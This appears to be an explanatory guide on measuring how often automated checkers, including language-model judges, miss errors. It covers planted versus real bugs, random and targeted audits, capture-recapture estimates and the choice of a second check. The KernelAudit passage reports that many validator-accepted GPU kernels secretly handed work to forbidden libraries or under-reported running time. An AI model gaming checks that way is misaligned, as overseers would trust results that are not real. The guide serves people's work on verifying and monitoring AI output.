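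Mahmud compared how often 12 models missed real and planted bugs in 42 circuit designs. Each design had a correct version, a version with a real bug made by a language model, and a version with a planted bug, usually a small change such as a swapped operator. The models missed the real bug in 28 of 504 verdicts (5.6%) but the planted bug in only 9 of 504 (1.8%). Relying on the planted bugs would therefore have underestimated the miss rate for real ones by a factor of about three. That factor is uncertain because the 504 verdicts on real bugs cover only 42 distinct bugs, and a few difficult ones could account for much of the gap.

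Planted errors can also make a checker look worse than it is, if the experimenter plants many errors of a kind that the checker often misses but that is rare in practice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) spread 100 planted errors evenly across categories in ten papers. There were seven errors that none of the tested systems found, and all of the systems struggled with omissions. This is good evidence of what these systems overlook, but nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so the overall detection rate may be different there.

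### Auditing accepted outputs

In an audit, someone takes a random sample of the outputs that the checker accepted in normal use and examines them more thoroughly. If 1% of all accepted outputs were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the auditor finds none, they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. At the same confidence level, finding no errors in n items puts the rate below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. Finding three errors in 300 would put the rate below about 2.6%.

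The auditor also has to recognise the errors. If the auditor detects only half of them, a clean sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 2% instead of 1%. If the auditor shares the checker's blind spot, finding no errors in the sample gives no evidence about how many it contains. An auditor should therefore have evidence that the checker lacked, such as the results of running the program.

A low error rate among accepted outputs doesn't necessarily mean that the checker is good. If a generator is right 99.5% of the time, a checker that accepts everything will probably do well in an audit. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves a relation that, for a checker that accepts or rejects, becomes

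error rate among accepted outputs = (share of all outputs that are wrong × μ) / share accepted.

Suppose a checker accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs, and 9 of those 900 are wrong. If 60 of the 100 rejected outputs are also wrong, the checker has missed 9 of 69 errors. Its miss rate is 13%, although only 1% of the accepted outputs are wrong. Measuring the miss rate therefore requires sampling both accepted and rejected outputs. The rejected sample also shows how many correct outputs the checker rejects.

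Auditing the most suspicious outputs is a good way to find errors. In a simulated database with errors in 15% of the records, *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) found 64% of the errors by reviewing the most suspicious tenth of the records, while a random tenth would contain about 10% of them. But such a sample exaggerates the overall error rate unless the auditor adjusts for how it was chosen. If an auditor examines 50 of 100 suspicious outputs and 50 of 900 ordinary ones, and finds 10 errors in the first group and 1 in the second, the raw error rate is 11%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimated 20 + 18 = 38 errors among 1,000 outputs, or 3.8%.

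An independent audit can expose errors that the original check wasn't designed to catch. In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) examined six automatic validators of GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Besides testing the results, the audit checked whether each kernel did the required work itself or handed it to a forbidden library, and whether the reported running time covered all the work. Of the accepted kernels on which the audit reached a verdict, 52% to 67% failed, depending on the validator. The pool included kernels that the team built to test the audit, so these figures don't estimate the error rate in ordinary use. In a blind review of 120 kernels, human judgments largely agreed with the audit.

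### Estimating errors that nobody found

Capture-recapture is a method for estimating how many errors two checkers both missed, without an answer key. Biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, applied the same idea to misprints.

Suppose one checker finds 40 errors, another finds 35, and 28 of these are the same. The second checker found 28 of the first one's 40, or 70%. If it also found 70% of all the errors, there must be 35/0.7 = 50. In general,

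estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both.

Together the two checkers found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 errors, so by this estimate only 3 remain.

Now suppose the text contains 30 more errors that neither checker can detect. The counts are still 40, 35 and 28, and the estimate is still 50, but the true total is 80 and 33 errors remain. The second checker found only 44% of all the errors. Its 70% success rate on the errors the first checker found was misleading because that sample included none of the 30 that neither checker can detect.

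The estimate is also too low when some errors are harder to find than others, even if the checkers work independently on each error. Suppose there are 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and each of two checkers finds 80% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. On average, each checker finds 50 errors, 34 of which the other also finds, so the estimate is about 74 instead of 100.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on NASA professionals' inspections of software requirements and compared the estimates with lists of known defects. These versions tended to underestimate the number of defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For some documents, the list contained only defects found later in development, so the estimates may have been even further below the true number.

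Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every such estimate depends on an untestable assumption about the cases that no source recorded. Models that fit the recorded cases equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. Adding checkers and using a more elaborate model doesn't remove the need for this assumption. They recommend giving no estimate if nothing justifies it. Kohli could count the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong only because people had labelled the items.

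An estimate based on overlap can also be too high. False alarms add to a checker's count but rarely match anything the other checker reports. If 10 of the first checker's 40 findings were false, the estimate should have been 30 × 35/28, or about 38, not 50. The estimate can also be too high when two checkers look for different kinds of error. *PROBE* (2026) found that coding agents recovered at most 20.8% of the bugs that software maintainers had fixed, although most of the agents' findings were real bugs. The agents tended to find local faults such as wrong arithmetic, while the maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs, so a small overlap between their lists doesn't necessarily mean that many bugs remain.

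### Comparing a possible second check

The best way to choose a second check is to test candidates on outputs that the first checker accepted. A candidate's overall miss rate is a poor guide, because a check that catches 80% of all errors may catch few of those that the first one missed. The test should count the errors each candidate catches and the correct outputs it wrongly rejects.

Suppose the first checker has accepted 850 correct outputs and 30 wrong ones, and the budget covers three more model calls per output. An evaluator could use them for three more passes by the same checker or for a separate question that takes three calls.

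| Use of the three calls | Missed errors caught, of 30 | Right outputs rejected, of 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Three more passes | 9 | 60 |
| Separate question | 14 | 75 |

In this invented example, the separate question catches 5 more errors and rejects 15 more correct outputs. It is the better choice if missing an error does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a correct output. Both options beat chance, since rejecting 75 of the 850 outputs at random would catch only two or three of the 30 errors.

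Thirty errors are too few to show which method catches more, though. Suppose the separate question caught 9 errors that the extra passes missed, and the extra passes caught 4 that the question missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time. With 300 missed errors and a split of 90 to 40, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Collecting 300 missed errors would take about 8,800 accepted outputs with known answers, which is practical mainly where a program can do the scoring.

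Reading the reasons for the rejections also helps. In Mahmud's tests, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty circuit designs but identified the real fault in only 41% of them. It also rejected 41% of the correct designs, so some of its catches were probably luck.

A new check should also be compared with improvements to the old one that need little extra compute. Mahmud's models normally gave a verdict and then a reason. Asking for the reason first raised the accuracy of three weaker models by an average of 8 points, with no extra calls. When told to trace the circuit step by step but still give the verdict first, they wrote responses three times as long, and their accuracy fell by about a point.
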